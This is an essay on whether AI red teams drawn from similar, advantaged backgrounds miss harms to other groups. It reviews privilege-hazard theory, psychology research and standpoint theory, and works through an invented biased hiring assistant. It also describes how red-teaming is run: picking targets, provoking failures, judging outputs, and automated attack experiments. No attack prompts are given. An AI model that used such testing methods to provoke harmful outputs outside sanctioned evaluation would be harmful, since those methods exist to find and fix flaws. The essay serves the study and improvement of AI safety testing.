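# Privilege hazard in AI red-teaming: do homogeneous test teams miss harms to other groups?

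## What is privilege hazard, and where could it affect AI red-teaming?

Privilege hazard is the tendency of people in advantaged positions to be poorly equipped to recognise oppression and harm that they do not experience. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein named it in *The Power Chapter*, the first chapter of their book *Data Feminism* (2020). They were writing about data science in general. Red-teaming is a narrower activity, in which people try to make an AI system fail or produce harmful output so that its developer can record and address the failure.

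If D'Ignazio and Klein are right, a red team whose members come from similar, advantaged backgrounds should miss harms that fall on other people. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) repeats the warning that homogeneous groups risk overlooking subtle stereotypes. Few studies have tested this directly, though. Much of the evidence comes from research on how people rate offensive content or from general psychology, and it may not apply to red-teaming.

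### What D'Ignazio and Klein claim

D'Ignazio and Klein argue that when data teams consist mostly of people from dominant groups, those people's perspectives gain outsized influence over decisions. They attribute this to "the ignorance of being on top" and say that it is usually unintentional. They ask the reader to imagine a straight, white man with technical credentials who lives in the United States. Landlords and lenders welcome him, strangers look kindly on him and his girlfriend holding hands in the street, and his social security number never holds up a job application. Because he has no trouble in these situations, he has little chance to learn that others do. An endnote in *Data Feminism* links this idea to the legal scholar Martha Mahoney, who wrote in 1993 that whiteness is "invisible as air to white people". The claim that people tend to overlook problems they don't face is psychological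 and needs its own evidence.

D'Ignazio and Klein use "privilege hazard" to describe what leaves people with good educations, respected credentials and accolades "so poorly equipped to recognize instances of oppression in the world". These people lack "the empiricism of lived experience", a phrase from a 2018 keynote by Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the organisation IT for Change. Lived experience is knowledge that people gain by going through a situation themselves, and calling it "empiricism" presents it as evidence. Without it, D'Ignazio and Klein argue, people are less able to foresee and prevent harm, identify existing problems, and imagine solutions. For example, someone who has never been turned away by an employer over an accent will probably not expect software to do so. They may also miss the problem when it appears on the screen, and may then propose a fix that leaves it in place.

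Nearly everyone who tests AI for a living has education, credentials and accolades, whatever their race or gender. D'Ignazio and Klein borrow their account of power from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who holds that there are "few pure victims and oppressors". One person can know a great deal from experience about one harm and nothing about another. So it is most useful to call a red team homogeneous in relation to a particular harm, when its members share most of the characteristics relevant to that harm. A team balanced between men and women can still be homogeneous in class, language or country.

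So far the claim is only that advantaged people are worse at noticing, and they could be worse and still notice a lot. Elsewhere in the chapter, D'Ignazio and Klein go much further. They write that elite white men dominate data science and AI, so it would be "a profound surprise" if these men could identify bias before releasing a system. They add that after release, the same men "lack the ability to detect harms and biases in their systems".

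These strong claims rest on a handful of cases in which someone from the affected group drew attention to the problem. A Black teenager pointed out that a Google search for "three Black teenagers" returned mugshots, while the same search for white teenagers returned wholesome stock photographs. After a program failed to detect her face, Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian-American graduate student, began the work that led to her audit of face-analysis software with Timnit Gebru. The endnote on the "lack the ability" sentence explains the abbreviation "cis het" and cites no study.

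Cases like these can't support so strong a claim. Bias that an engineer spots and removes before launch rarely makes the news, so a collection of public failures doesn't show how often developers catch it. One counter-example would also refute "lack the ability" if D'Ignazio and Klein meant it literally, and the chapter itself describes a case that counts against it. Amazon was developing a tool to screen job applicants, somebody noticed that it downgraded CVs containing the word "women", and Amazon cancelled the project.

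D'Ignazio and Klein allow that advantaged people might learn to see more, but not much more. They write that if the 79 percent of Google's engineers who were male had training in structural oppression, their overrepresentation "might be very slightly less of a problem". This modest claim is empirical and worth testing, but they offer no data for it.

They also don't expect a more varied workforce to be enough. They write that equitable representation is important but "remains window dressing" unless the institutions that produce biased outcomes change too. This makes their position hard to test as a whole, because it would still hold if a varied team failed to make a product safer. An experiment can test the part about noticing harms by giving different people the same system, time and instructions and comparing what they find.

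Four years later, *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) restated the programme for AI. It describes AI researchers as a narrow group, heavily dominated by white cisgender men, and asks for preventative evaluation of models "as a basic starting point". That request would make little sense if testers could never find bias before release, so it fits the modest claim better. The paper also argues that knowledge becomes more accurate when people pool their perspectives and pay particular attention to those most directly affected by an issue.

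Klein and D'Ignazio, citing Mona Sloane and colleagues, caution that participation can be tokenising or come too late to influence a design. They also describe how research teams led by Black women were the first to document misogynistic and racist material in LAION, a collection of images and text. By their account, the people behind LAION took note only when white researchers at Stanford replicated the work.

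### The four steps of red-teaming

By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for a group that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, while a blue team represented the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Computer security specialists adopted the method to look for weaknesses in networks, and AI developers followed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and counted discriminatory outputs among the flaws.

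Red-teaming's military and security origins still shape what testers look for. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They argue that the field still tends to picture a threat as a malicious person trying to break the system, and that this picture sidelines harms such as reinforcing racial stereotypes or marginalising dialects. Privilege hazard concerns harms of this kind, which can affect ordinary users who aren't attacking the system.

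Red-teaming procedures vary between organisations. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China and found a typical workflow of hypothesising the risks, designing tests, running them and proposing mitigations. A slightly different division is more useful for examining who notices what: choosing what to test, provoking failures, judging the outputs, and deciding what to report and fix. Judging is a separate step because the red teamer, who writes the inputs, and the annotator, who decides whether an output is harmful, can be different people.

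An invented example shows how a harm can be missed at each step. A company builds a hiring assistant that reads job applications, summarizes each candidate and gives a score. The model learned from past hiring decisions, and it marks down people from a poor coastal region. Local school names and turns of phrase lower the score, though the region's name has no effect. The red team has eight members of mixed race and gender, all of whom grew up in or near the capital.

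The testers begin by choosing what to test. They list race, sex, age and disability because discrimination law names them. No interviewer has ever remarked on these testers' accents, so region does not come up. The later steps will then miss regional bias unless somebody happens to find it while looking for another problem. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue more generally that testers construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics, rather than discovering it as a fixed thing. Harms that people know from lived experience, such as misgendering or cultural erasure, are rarely a formal part of the process.

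But a team might not choose its own list. One person interviewed by Ren and colleagues received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would reproduce any of them. A tester from the coast with the same assignment would miss the regional harm too, so a gap at this step is weak evidence of privilege hazard unless the testers were free to choose the list.

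Suppose someone does add region to the list. The testers now have to provoke the failure. One of them takes a strong CV, adds the sentence "I come from the coast", and sees no change in the score. The bias depends on details that an outsider would hardly think to include, such as a particular secondary school, a season in a fish-processing plant, or a phrase in the cover letter that sounds careless to people in the capital. Hofmann and colleagues, whose study Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite, found something similar in real language models, which assigned lower-prestige jobs to speakers of African-American English.

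Time limits make such harms harder to find. In the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, some testers with little time kept probing the same risk area because harmful output was easy to get there. Harms that take local knowledge to trigger will seldom be that easy to find. A linguist who had studied the region's speech could write the same cover letter without having grown up on the coast. But few red teams can count on having such a linguist if *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) is right that most employee red teamers have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical domains.

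Now suppose a tester finds the right cover letter, and the assistant's summary reads, "Warm, informal manner; may need coaching before client-facing work." An annotator from the capital may see sensible advice, while one from the coast may recognise a polite rejection they have met before. The annotator from the capital could fail to flag the remark for two reasons. They may have poor sensitivity, meaning they cannot tell it from a harmless remark, or a high threshold, meaning they see the slight but want more evidence before calling it harmful. Clearer examples of the harm might improve sensitivity, while a high threshold may call only for a different instruction about when to flag.

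If the annotator does flag the summary, someone still has to decide whether to include it in the report, how serious it is, and whether to change the model. A manager who shares the team's background may think that a coastal manner really is a drawback with clients, which would be privilege hazard again. Or the manager may understand the harm and want to ship the product anyway. Ren and colleagues heard many accounts of companies putting other interests ahead of safety in this way. Red-teaming often began only after the software was finished. One tester's boss hinted that the tester should let the blue team, which defends the system, win to avoid trouble later. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said the aim was to be the second least compliant company in AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst.

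All six exercises in the review by Feffer and colleagues found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The review also found no standards for disclosing results, so outsiders cannot always tell whether testers missed a harm or found one that the company left alone.

These losses compound. In a made-up example where a harm has a 70 percent chance of getting through each of four independent steps, its chance of getting through all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. If testers always provoked the harm, that figure would rise to about 34 percent. In practice the steps are not independent, since a single colleague from the coast might push the problem through all of them. Even so, a study of one step provides only limited evidence about the finished product, and evidence on finding harms has to be kept separate from evidence on judging them.

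### What the idea predicts

Read modestly and applied to these steps, the idea yields predictions that an experiment could contradict. The in-group is the people who belong to the group that a given output may harm, and the out-group is everyone else. With equal time, tools and instructions, out-group testers should:

1. think of fewer harms to that group when asked what could go wrong;
2. provoke fewer such harms, even after someone has told them which group to consider;
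3. rate the same harmful outputs as milder than in-group members do;
4. not know what they missed, so that their confidence in their coverage (the share of possible harms, groups and situations that their tests reach) stays high when the coverage is low.

Any of these predictions could turn out false. For example, people who have put up with slights for years might shrug them off and give the milder ratings themselves. The fourth prediction is the hardest to check because it requires an independent record of what there was to find, and nobody has a complete one for a real system. Researchers could address this by planting known faults in a system, like the one in the invented hiring assistant.

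Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for red teams to answer before they start, including how homogeneous the team is and what blind spots its composition may produce. If the fourth prediction holds, a team can easily see how homogeneous it is but will need someone else's help to identify its blind spots.

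## Why might advantage hide harm from the people who have it?

D'Ignazio and Klein describe a tendency but don't test what causes it. Psychologists have mostly pursued two explanations. Advantaged people may never have learned about a harm, or they may have a motive to avoid looking at it. Standpoint theorists, most of them feminist philosophers and sociologists, ask instead what a person's place in society makes easy or hard to know.

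Which of these explanations is right affects what a red team should do. If testers lack information, their company can supply it, but if they are protecting a flattering picture of themselves, the same information may make them more defensive. The experiments below are general psychology, mostly about race, gender and class in the United States, and none of the participants were testing an AI system.

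### Too few concepts

Wu and Dunning (2020) argue in *Hypocognition and the Invisibility of Social Privilege* that members of dominant groups are hypocognitive of their own advantages, meaning they have few or no mental concepts for them. This makes instances of those advantages hard to recall, produce or recognise. For example, a walker whose only concepts for birds are "duck" and "pigeon" will recognise few of the species in a marsh, however good their eyesight.

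Advantage is hard to form a concept of because it often consists of something not happening. Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of not being mistreated by the police. A driver whom officers wave through instead of searching has no incident to remember.

In *Invisibility of Social Privilege to Those Who Have It*, a series of eight studies, Wu and Dunning measured knowledge of discrimination much as psychologists measure expertise in any subject. When asked for examples, men listed fewer instances of gender discrimination than women did. White participants listed fewer instances of racial discrimination than Black participants did and, in another study, fewer than Asian participants did.

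In memory tests, men recalled fewer items from a list of things people do to defend themselves against violence, and White participants recalled fewer items from a list of examples of racial discrimination. After a TEDx talk about gender discrimination, men remembered fewer of the speaker's examples and did worse even when they only had to recognise them. In a classification task, White participants took longer than Asian participants to label examples as discriminatory.

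Men may produce short lists only because they find the task dull or irritating and give up early. A memory test can help rule this out if researchers mix unrelated filler items in with the examples of discrimination. Bored participants will forget the fillers too, while people who lack the relevant concepts should forget mainly the discrimination. However, the test can't rule out that participants are motivated to forget discrimination in particular.

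Right-handers listed fewer handedness-related hassles than left-handers did. Hardly anyone's self-respect depends on being right-handed, so such a gap can arise without guilt. Guilt may still play a part when the subject is race. The handedness result is also less surprising than the others, because left-handers can draw on their own memories of years of struggling with scissors.

Listing examples resembles choosing what to test, so these results give some indirect support to the prediction that out-group testers will think of fewer harms. They are weaker evidence about how well testers judge outputs. White participants were slower to classify the examples, but a slow answer can still be correct, and the delay may not matter for an annotator with a minute for each output.

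A red team would also want to know how large the gaps are. A longer session might close most of the difference if men think of four examples where women think of five, but probably not if men think of only one. The abstract of *Invisibility of Social Privilege to Those Who Have It* gives the direction of each difference but not its size. The 2020 chapter is a narrative review, so it describes studies without combining their results into an average effect.

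Wu and Dunning conclude in *Hypocognition*, a more general review, that people can't be expected to know when they are in this state. That fits the prediction that testers will not know what they missed. If a manager asks the eight testers from the capital whether they have thought of everything, they may sincerely answer yes.

### What people know about past racism

According to the Marley hypothesis, named after a Bob Marley lyric about knowing your history, White Americans perceive less racism today partly because they know less about past racism.

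Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013), in *The Marley Hypothesis*, tested this with White students from a midwestern university and Black students from two historically Black universities. The Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance* reports that there were 199 White students and 74 Black students. The students marked statements about past racist incidents as true or false. Some of the incidents were well documented, and the others were plausible ones that the researchers had invented.

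Without the invented incidents, a student who believed every accusation of racism would get a perfect score. Black students accepted more of the real incidents than White students did, but no more of the invented ones. They were therefore better at telling fact from fiction, not merely more willing to believe that something racist had happened. This counts against a common suspicion about such surveys, which Salter had described in an earlier thesis, that Black Americans see racism where there is none.

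White students also perceived less racism in the present, both in single incidents and in society as a whole. The difference in historical knowledge statistically explained part of this gap, but this analysis can't show which came first. Learning about past racism may make people more likely to see it now, but people who already think racism is common may also read more about its history.

The comparison also has a problem, because the two groups attended different universities. Nelson (2010), in *The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity in Perception*, notes that many historically Black colleges require courses in African American studies. Her dissertation lists other sources of the same knowledge, including parents who prepare their children for unfair treatment, Black media, and Black history programmes at school. Nearly all of this is teaching rather than lived experience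 in D'Ignazio and Klein's sense, and a White student could take the same classes.

In *Ignoring History, Denying Racism*, Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2019) removed the difference in universities by recruiting 111 White and 43 Black students from the same racially diverse university. The White students still knew less about past racism than the Black students, and this again helped to explain why they were more inclined to deny systemic racism.

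But Strickhouser, Zell and Harris (2018), in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, did not replicate the finding in two studies in another region, with 228 White and 192 Black students in all. Neither study found a significant difference between the groups in historical knowledge, so knowledge could not explain why they perceived racism differently. The difference in perception was also only a quarter to a half of its original size. Strickhouser and colleagues suggest that White people who have more contact with Black people may learn more of this history from them.

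In the latest study, *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression*, Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025) tested 205 Black and White participants on the history of voting rights. Knowledge of that history helped to explain the racial gap in perceived racism when participants identified strongly with their racial group.

Salter co-authored all three papers that support the hypothesis, and a separate team ran the failed replications, so the claim that White Americans in general know less should be treated with caution. The link between knowledge and perception looks better supported, because Zell also found a version of it. He and a colleague surveyed 463 White adults for *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022). Participants took a quiz of 16 true-or-false statements, according to PsyPost's *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive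 less racism*. White Republicans knew less about historical racism than White Democrats and perceived less present-day racism.

Everyone in that survey had the same racial advantage, yet their knowledge varied with their politics. A red-team tester's race is therefore a rough guide to what the tester knows. A company would learn more about that knowledge from a short quiz that includes some invented items than from a demographic form.

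### Reasons to look away

L. Taylor Phillips and Brian Lowery have developed the main alternative to the ignorance account. People like to believe they earned what they have. Evidence that they had help threatens this belief, so they find ways to discount it.

Stanford GSB's *Why White People Downplay Their Individual Racial Privileges* describes experiments that Phillips and Lowery published in 2015, the first with 185 White participants. White people who saw evidence that their race was an advantage claimed more hardships in their own lives than those who had not seen it. Pacific Standard reports that the last experiment, with 234 White participants, linked these claims to weaker support for affirmative action. Phillips and Lowery conclude that people may accept that their group is privileged but revise their own life stories to deny that they benefited personally.

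These claims of extra hardship seem to be motivated, because participants stopped making them if they first did a self-affirmation exercise, in which people reflect on something that makes them feel good about themselves. The exercise contains no information about racism, so a lack of information can't have been the whole cause of the claims.

The same pattern appears with class. In *I Ain't No Fortunate One*, Phillips and Lowery report eight experiments in which people who learned of their own class privilege claimed more hardship and harder work. According to Stanford GSB's *Why People Who Have It Easy Claim They Had It Rough*, when one experiment left them less room to claim hardship, they claimed to be hard workers and spent longer on a word puzzle to back this up. A simple lack of information does not easily explain the extra time.

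Phillips and Lowery argue more broadly that privilege is hard to see because many people cover up their own advantages to feel innocent, not because it is invisible by nature. Together, they obscure advantages across society, even from people who have no urge to hide their own. On this view, ignorance and motive are compatible explanations, since one generation's reluctance to talk about a subject could leave the next without the concepts for it.

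It is less clear that this motive would make a red team miss harms. The experiments mostly measure whether people think they themselves benefit, while a tester has to judge whether an output hurts somebody else. *Framing Inequity Safely*, which Lowery co-wrote, reports experiments that separate these two judgments. White participants who received threatening feedback on a test of intelligence or personality reported less White privilege than those who received flattering feedback, but the threat did not change their estimates of discrimination against Black people. In a second experiment, the threat lowered perceived privilege only among participants who identified strongly as White.

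If that result carries over, a tester could be defensive about their own career and still spot a racist summary of a job application. But Nelson's dissertation describes an experiment by Adams, Thomas and O'Brien in which White participants who had affirmed themselves were more willing to perceive racism in events and policies. In that experiment, relieving the threat did change what people saw happening to others. Testers may also have a stake that these participants lacked, since an engineer who helped build the hiring assistant has a reason to hope it is fair.

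Power itself may affect whether people notice unfairness. PsyPost's *Powerful people are quick to notice injustice when they are the victim* (2015) describes four experiments in which participants who were led to think about powerful situations were quicker to perceive unfair treatment of themselves, but less likely to notice it when they benefited or when somebody else was the victim. Thinking about power for a few minutes can't make anyone forget a concept, so attention would have to explain the difference. Many results from this kind of priming have failed to replicate, so this one deserves only modest weight.

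### Teaching people about discrimination

People who lack the concepts to recognize a harm need examples, history and vocabulary, while people who feel threatened may first need reassurance or a question that doesn't accuse them. Teaching has had mixed results in several experiments.

In the last of Wu and Dunning's eight studies, participants watched a transgender woman describe the discrimination she met while living as a woman. Afterwards, both men and women were more aware of male privilege and gender discrimination. The change among women is somewhat hard to explain under the ignorance account, which implies that they should have known most of this already. They may have learned something from a speaker who could compare how people treated her before and after she began living as a woman. Alternatively, both men and women may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear and answered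 accordingly.

Bonam and colleagues taught people about the racist history of US housing policy. Those who had the lesson acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group did. The experiment is better evidence than the surveys because the researchers controlled who learned the history.

When Rojas Melo Silva and colleagues taught 243 people about racism in the history of voting policy, the lesson worked best for White and Black participants who identified weakly with their racial group. Among White participants who identified strongly as White, it reduced the amount of racism they perceived. A threat to their identity could explain why learning facts had this effect, but a simple lack of facts can't.

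Brown, Phillips and Craig (2026), in *Lay beliefs of privilege*, ran 12 studies of what ordinary people take "privilege" to mean. People who thought of it as structural and pervasive were more likely to recognise it, while thinking of it as invisible could make it harder to recognise. This complicates introducing privilege hazard to a team of engineers, because the usual introduction is that they have an advantage they can't see.

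Researchers disagree about whether to name White privilege. Quarles (2022), in *New study indicates that invoking “white privilege” often backfires*, cites research on social media to warn against the term. Portland Psychotherapy's *Does Talking About White Privilege Backfire?* describes a study of White students at one university in which softer language was not reliably better. Neither result is much help to a company deciding how to brief paid testers, who have to do the work whether or not they like the wording.

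These experiments all measured whether people agreed that privilege or discrimination exists, but red-teamers need to recognize specific harms. A tester could finish a lesson agreeing that discrimination exists and still not know which phrase in a cover letter would trigger a harmful response from the hiring assistant. They might also start flagging everything, including harmless remarks. An experiment on training testers would therefore need both harmful and harmless outputs, just as Nelson, Adams and Salter needed both real and invented incidents.

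### A standpoint has to be achieved

Standpoint theory is the view that social position shapes what people can readily know, and that some marginalised positions can give better access to some truths. Its main proponents deny that oppressed people are automatically right about oppression, though critics often interpret the theory that way.

Nancy Hartsock's 1983 essay *The Feminist Standpoint* adapted an argument from Marx, who held that workers could understand capitalism in a way that owners could not, because workers saw production as well as the market. Hartsock argued that women's work in the home and in raising children similarly kept them in contact with needs that men could leave to somebody else. She thought that the view available to a ruling group was "partial and perverse", but that it also shaped how subordinate people saw things, because the ruling group organises the world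 everyone has to live in. In her account, subordinate people have to struggle to achieve a standpoint of their own, through analysis and through trying to change their situation.

Patricia Hill Collins gave a concrete example of this idea in her 1986 article *Learning from the Outsider Within*. Black women who worked as servants in White households saw the families up close but knew they would never belong to them. Collins argued that this position let the women notice things the families took for granted. She saw Black women in academic sociology as being in a similar position, because they had learned the discipline's assumptions and could see where these failed to fit their own lives.

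The servants Collins describes knew both their own community and their employers' world, but the employers could get by knowing only their own. This is a reason to expect disadvantaged people to know more about advantaged people than advantaged people know about them, an asymmetry that mere difference between the groups would not produce. In the invented example of the hiring assistant, an applicant from the coast has to learn how people in the capital talk to get a job there, while a recruiter in the capital can do well for decades without learning anything about the coast.

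In her 1991 book *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?*, Sandra Harding proposed that researchers start from the lives of marginalised people when they choose their questions. She did not think that marginalised people would supply all the answers, or that only they could do the research. Men could learn to start from women's lives, though it would take work. Harding called the result "strong objectivity" because researchers would examine the assumptions they all shared, which colleagues would miss when checking each other's work in the ordinary way.

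Harding's proposal fits red-teaming closely. If eight testers all come from the capital, they can check one another's work carefully and still miss an omission they all made. Her remedy is to begin with the experience of someone applying from the coast. A tester from the capital could do that, given interviews, time and some humility.

In her 2003 essay *Why Standpoint Matters*, Alison Wylie argued that a defensible standpoint theory must not treat social groups as if all their members shared an essence, and must not grant anyone automatic authority. Whether a social position helps depends on what someone is trying to find out. Wylie's example is Blanche White, a Black housekeeper who solves crimes in Barbara Neely's novels. Blanche learns a great deal because her employers barely notice her, but she also has to work out how the facts fit together.

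It is fairly safe to say that people in different positions have different experiences. A woman who uses a wheelchair knows which entrances have steps because she has to. A standpoint in the full sense also requires her to work out why architects keep putting steps there, usually by comparing notes with other people who have met the same problem. A company that hires a tester for who they are is counting on their knowledge from experience. It may not get an understanding of the causes, which could matter more when the harm is a pattern across thousands of outputs that no single user would see.

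Helen Longino objected in the 1990s that the theory seems circular. To decide whose position gives the better view of society, one already needs a reliable account of how society works, and it is unclear from which position anyone should produce that account. Bat-Ami Bar On pointed out that people are marginal in many different ways, so no one marginalised group can claim the best view. Uma Narayan, who was sympathetic to the theory, warned against romanticising life between two worlds. Some people in that situation gain a critical view of both, but others keep the two halves of their lives apart or reject one of them.

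Longino's objection is less of a problem in red-teaming than in philosophy, because nobody has to settle in advance who understands society best. Researchers can plant faults in a system and count which testers find them, though this can't show who would notice harms that nobody has yet described.

*Pro-Diversity Beliefs and the Diverse Person's Burden* explains that standpoint theory, unlike the business case for diversity, does not rely on variety within a group. A group made up entirely of Black women is no more varied than a group of White men, but it may be better placed to understand how racism and sexism combine. Similarly, eight testers from the coast would be a homogeneous team, but standpoint theory would favour them over the eight from the capital for finding regional bias, while someone who values variety for its own sake would want a mixture.

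### Groups contain different people

Belonging to a disadvantaged group may not be enough to produce insight into that disadvantage, because members of the same group can explain it differently. In *Do Members of Disadvantaged Groups Explain Group Status With Group Stereotypes?*, 91.2 percent of gay and lesbian participants mentioned systemic reasons for their group's standing in society, as did 89.6 percent of Black participants, 78.5 percent of elderly participants and 67.7 percent of overweight participants.

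A clear majority in every group pointed to systemic reasons, which fits the idea that disadvantage teaches people something. But about a third of the overweight participants did not. Some may have known about systemic reasons and written about something else. Others may blame themselves or accept what everyone around them believes about weight, as Hartsock would expect of people who have not yet struggled to reach another view. A company that recruited only one overweight tester to look for harms to overweight people would therefore risk choosing someone who would miss them.

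Few people are disadvantaged in every respect, so it matters whether experiencing one disadvantage helps a person understand another. In interviews for *‘A learning process that never ends’*, activists from advantaged groups described how they had become aware of their privilege. Sina, who is White, said her experience of sexism gave her a reference point for understanding racism, though she did not think the two were the same. Others credited a book, a university seminar or contact with people who lacked their advantages. Committed activists like these are probably better than most people at drawing such comparisons.

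Some evidence points the other way. The literature review in *Before allyship* observes that many people think of themselves mainly in terms of their disadvantages, even when they also have advantages. *Intergroup Inequality Heightens Reports of Discrimination along Alternative Identity Dimensions*, by Brown and Craig, found that people who are advantaged in one respect may respond to inequality by stressing the discrimination they face in another. For example, a White woman who reads about racism may report more sexism, and even if her reports are accurate, they do not help her find the racism.

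A tester who has experienced one kind of discrimination may be alert to other kinds, or may feel that they already understand the subject and look no further. Companies can't tell which from a tester's gender or race, and this matters for how they count diversity.

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò adds a problem of selection in his 2020 essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*. He accepts that knowledge depends on social position and that marginalised people have some advantages in gaining it, but he criticises the habit of acting on this by deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group is present. Schools, employers, borders and prisons have already filtered who can be present. The people who got through are seldom typical of the group others ask them to speak for, and they may have been spared the troubles that others want to hear about.

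A made-up example shows how strong the filter can be. Suppose 10,000 people from the coast apply to the company that makes the hiring assistant, and 4,000 of them have lost a job because of the way they speak. The company hires 4 of those 4,000 (0.1 percent) and 60 of the other 6,000 (1 percent). People who know the harm at first hand then make up 40 percent of the applicants but only about 6 percent of the 64 hired. If the red team picks one of the 64 at random to represent the coast, it will most likely pick someone who has never lost a job because of their accent.

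That person may still know more than their colleagues. They have cousins on the coast, recognise the school names, and have perhaps learned to soften their vowels on the phone. Táíwò's argument makes it less safe to infer their experience from their origins, but it doesn't make them useless as a tester.

Táíwò also doubts that suffering reliably teaches people anything. "Oppression is not a prep school", he writes. Pain can narrow people's attention to their own case, and deferring to those who have suffered makes them responsible for insights they may not have. He would rather people built institutions that work for those outside the room. In one of his examples, residents of Flint, Michigan, who knew something was wrong with their tap water worked with scientists who could measure the contamination without having drunk the water themselves.

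## Who tests AI systems, and how much is known about them?

Privilege hazard is a practical problem for red-teaming only if red teams are homogeneous. D'Ignazio and Klein had figures for Google's engineers, but a company's red team may have a quite different makeup from its engineering staff, and a lot of red-teaming takes place outside the company.

Nobody has published enough to settle whether the diversity of a company's staff limits its internal red-teaming. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes this as unclear. Its four authors all work at Microsoft Research but used no internal Microsoft information, so their uncertainty reflects what outsiders can know.

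### Four kinds of tester

Companies use their own employees, contracted experts, crowd workers and public volunteers to test AI systems. These testers differ in how much say they have over what to test.

Gillespie and colleagues write that employees usually understand how the models work and have secure jobs. But they may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request, and non-disclosure agreements may keep them from raising concerns in public. They may also lack linguistic, historical, legal or ethical expertise, which their employers do not reward. This description is plausible, but the essay gives no figures for it.

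The essay's concern about employees is based mainly on a comparison with social media. Platforms first asked their own engineers and other staff to decide which posts were harmful, and one early rule was "Feel bad? Take it down". Companies that began this way often underestimated the harms faced by women, racial and ethnic minorities, and people with stigmatised sexual and gender identities. This is a precedent for privilege hazard, but moderators judged posts that users had already written, whereas red teamers also have to provoke the harmful output themselves.

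Contracted experts bring knowledge that the staff lack. OpenAI consulted more than 50 of them before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Experts may be free to choose how they attack a model, but the company has already narrowed the targets by choosing which experts to consult. Someone who knows how to steal passwords is unlikely to test how the invented hiring assistant evaluates a season of work in a fish-processing plant.

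Crowd workers take short paid tasks through online platforms. Some choose their own targets, and others test a category the organisers name. Volunteers at public events also work within limits the organisers set. More than 2,000 people tested chatbots at one such event, the DEF CON hacking conference, in 2023.

These groups also differ in how much time they have. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, crowd workers and event volunteers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources. So if a crowd finds fewer subtle harms than a team of specialists, the reason may be that its members had less time.

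Feffer and colleagues also point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its members have conflicts of interest. An outside team may be more willing to recommend it but usually can't enforce the recommendation. The researchers suggest using a mix of internal and outside testers, with some way to hold the company accountable for how it responds to their advice.

Red-teaming is increasingly automated. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 relied on people. A language model that writes attacks has no demographic background, but a person usually writes its instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues conclude that red-teaming instructions implicitly limit which harms an exercise can reveal.

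To test how much instructions matter, the researchers ran 22,500 simulated attacks, changing only the instructions and keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. No people took part as testers, so the experiment can't show how a human crowd would respond. It does suggest how privilege hazard could persist when testing is automated. If an engineer from the capital leaves region out of the instructions for testing the hiring assistant, every automated tester that uses them may leave it out too.

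### What the 2022 figures show

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) contains the fullest demographic table for a red team. Anthropic researchers recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to talk with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. Only 115 of the workers completed a demographic survey.

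Google's paper on its dialogue model, *LaMDA* (2022), has tables describing two groups of people, all in the United States. The first group, made up of employees, employee volunteers and crowd workers, held conversations with the model, including some meant to provoke unsafe replies. The second group, 116 crowd-worker annotators, judged whether the replies were safe.

| Share of respondents | Ganguli and colleagues, red teamers | *LaMDA*, conversation writers | *LaMDA*, annotators |
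|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 37% | 46% |
| White | 82% | 62% | 41% |
| Black | 9% | 13% | 27% |
| Asian | 3% | 22% | 11% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1% | 14% | 15% |
| College or graduate degree | 64% | 91% | 77% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. Google's participants could be counted under more than one ethnicity, and some of its conversation writers were counted more than once because they returned for another session. In the Anthropic survey, the ethnicity counts add up to exactly 115, so each person seems to have picked one category. A Hispanic worker who ticked "White" would have been counted only in the 82 percent, which may partly explain why the table shows a single Hispanic person.

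Women were a slight majority of Anthropic's respondents, and fewer than half of Google's annotators were White, so neither group was mostly white men. The groups were much less balanced in education. Ganguli and colleagues cite a census figure of 32.9 percent for American adults with at least a college degree. The share was roughly twice as high among Anthropic's respondents and nine in ten among Google's conversation writers.

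Anthropic's table describes only the workers who answered a survey, and they may not represent the people who did most of the testing. About 50 workers produced around 80 percent of the 38,961 attacks. If those 50 answered the survey at the same rate as everyone else, only about 18 of them are in the table. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check this, and Ganguli and colleagues could not examine whether workers from different groups attacked the model differently. A test of privilege hazard would need that comparison.

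Anthropic let the workers choose their topics and did not define harm for them. When reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks, "discrimination and injustice" and "hate speech and offensive language" were among the five most common labels. So a mostly White crowd tested for discrimination without being told to, which is weak evidence against the strongest reading of D'Ignazio and Klein.

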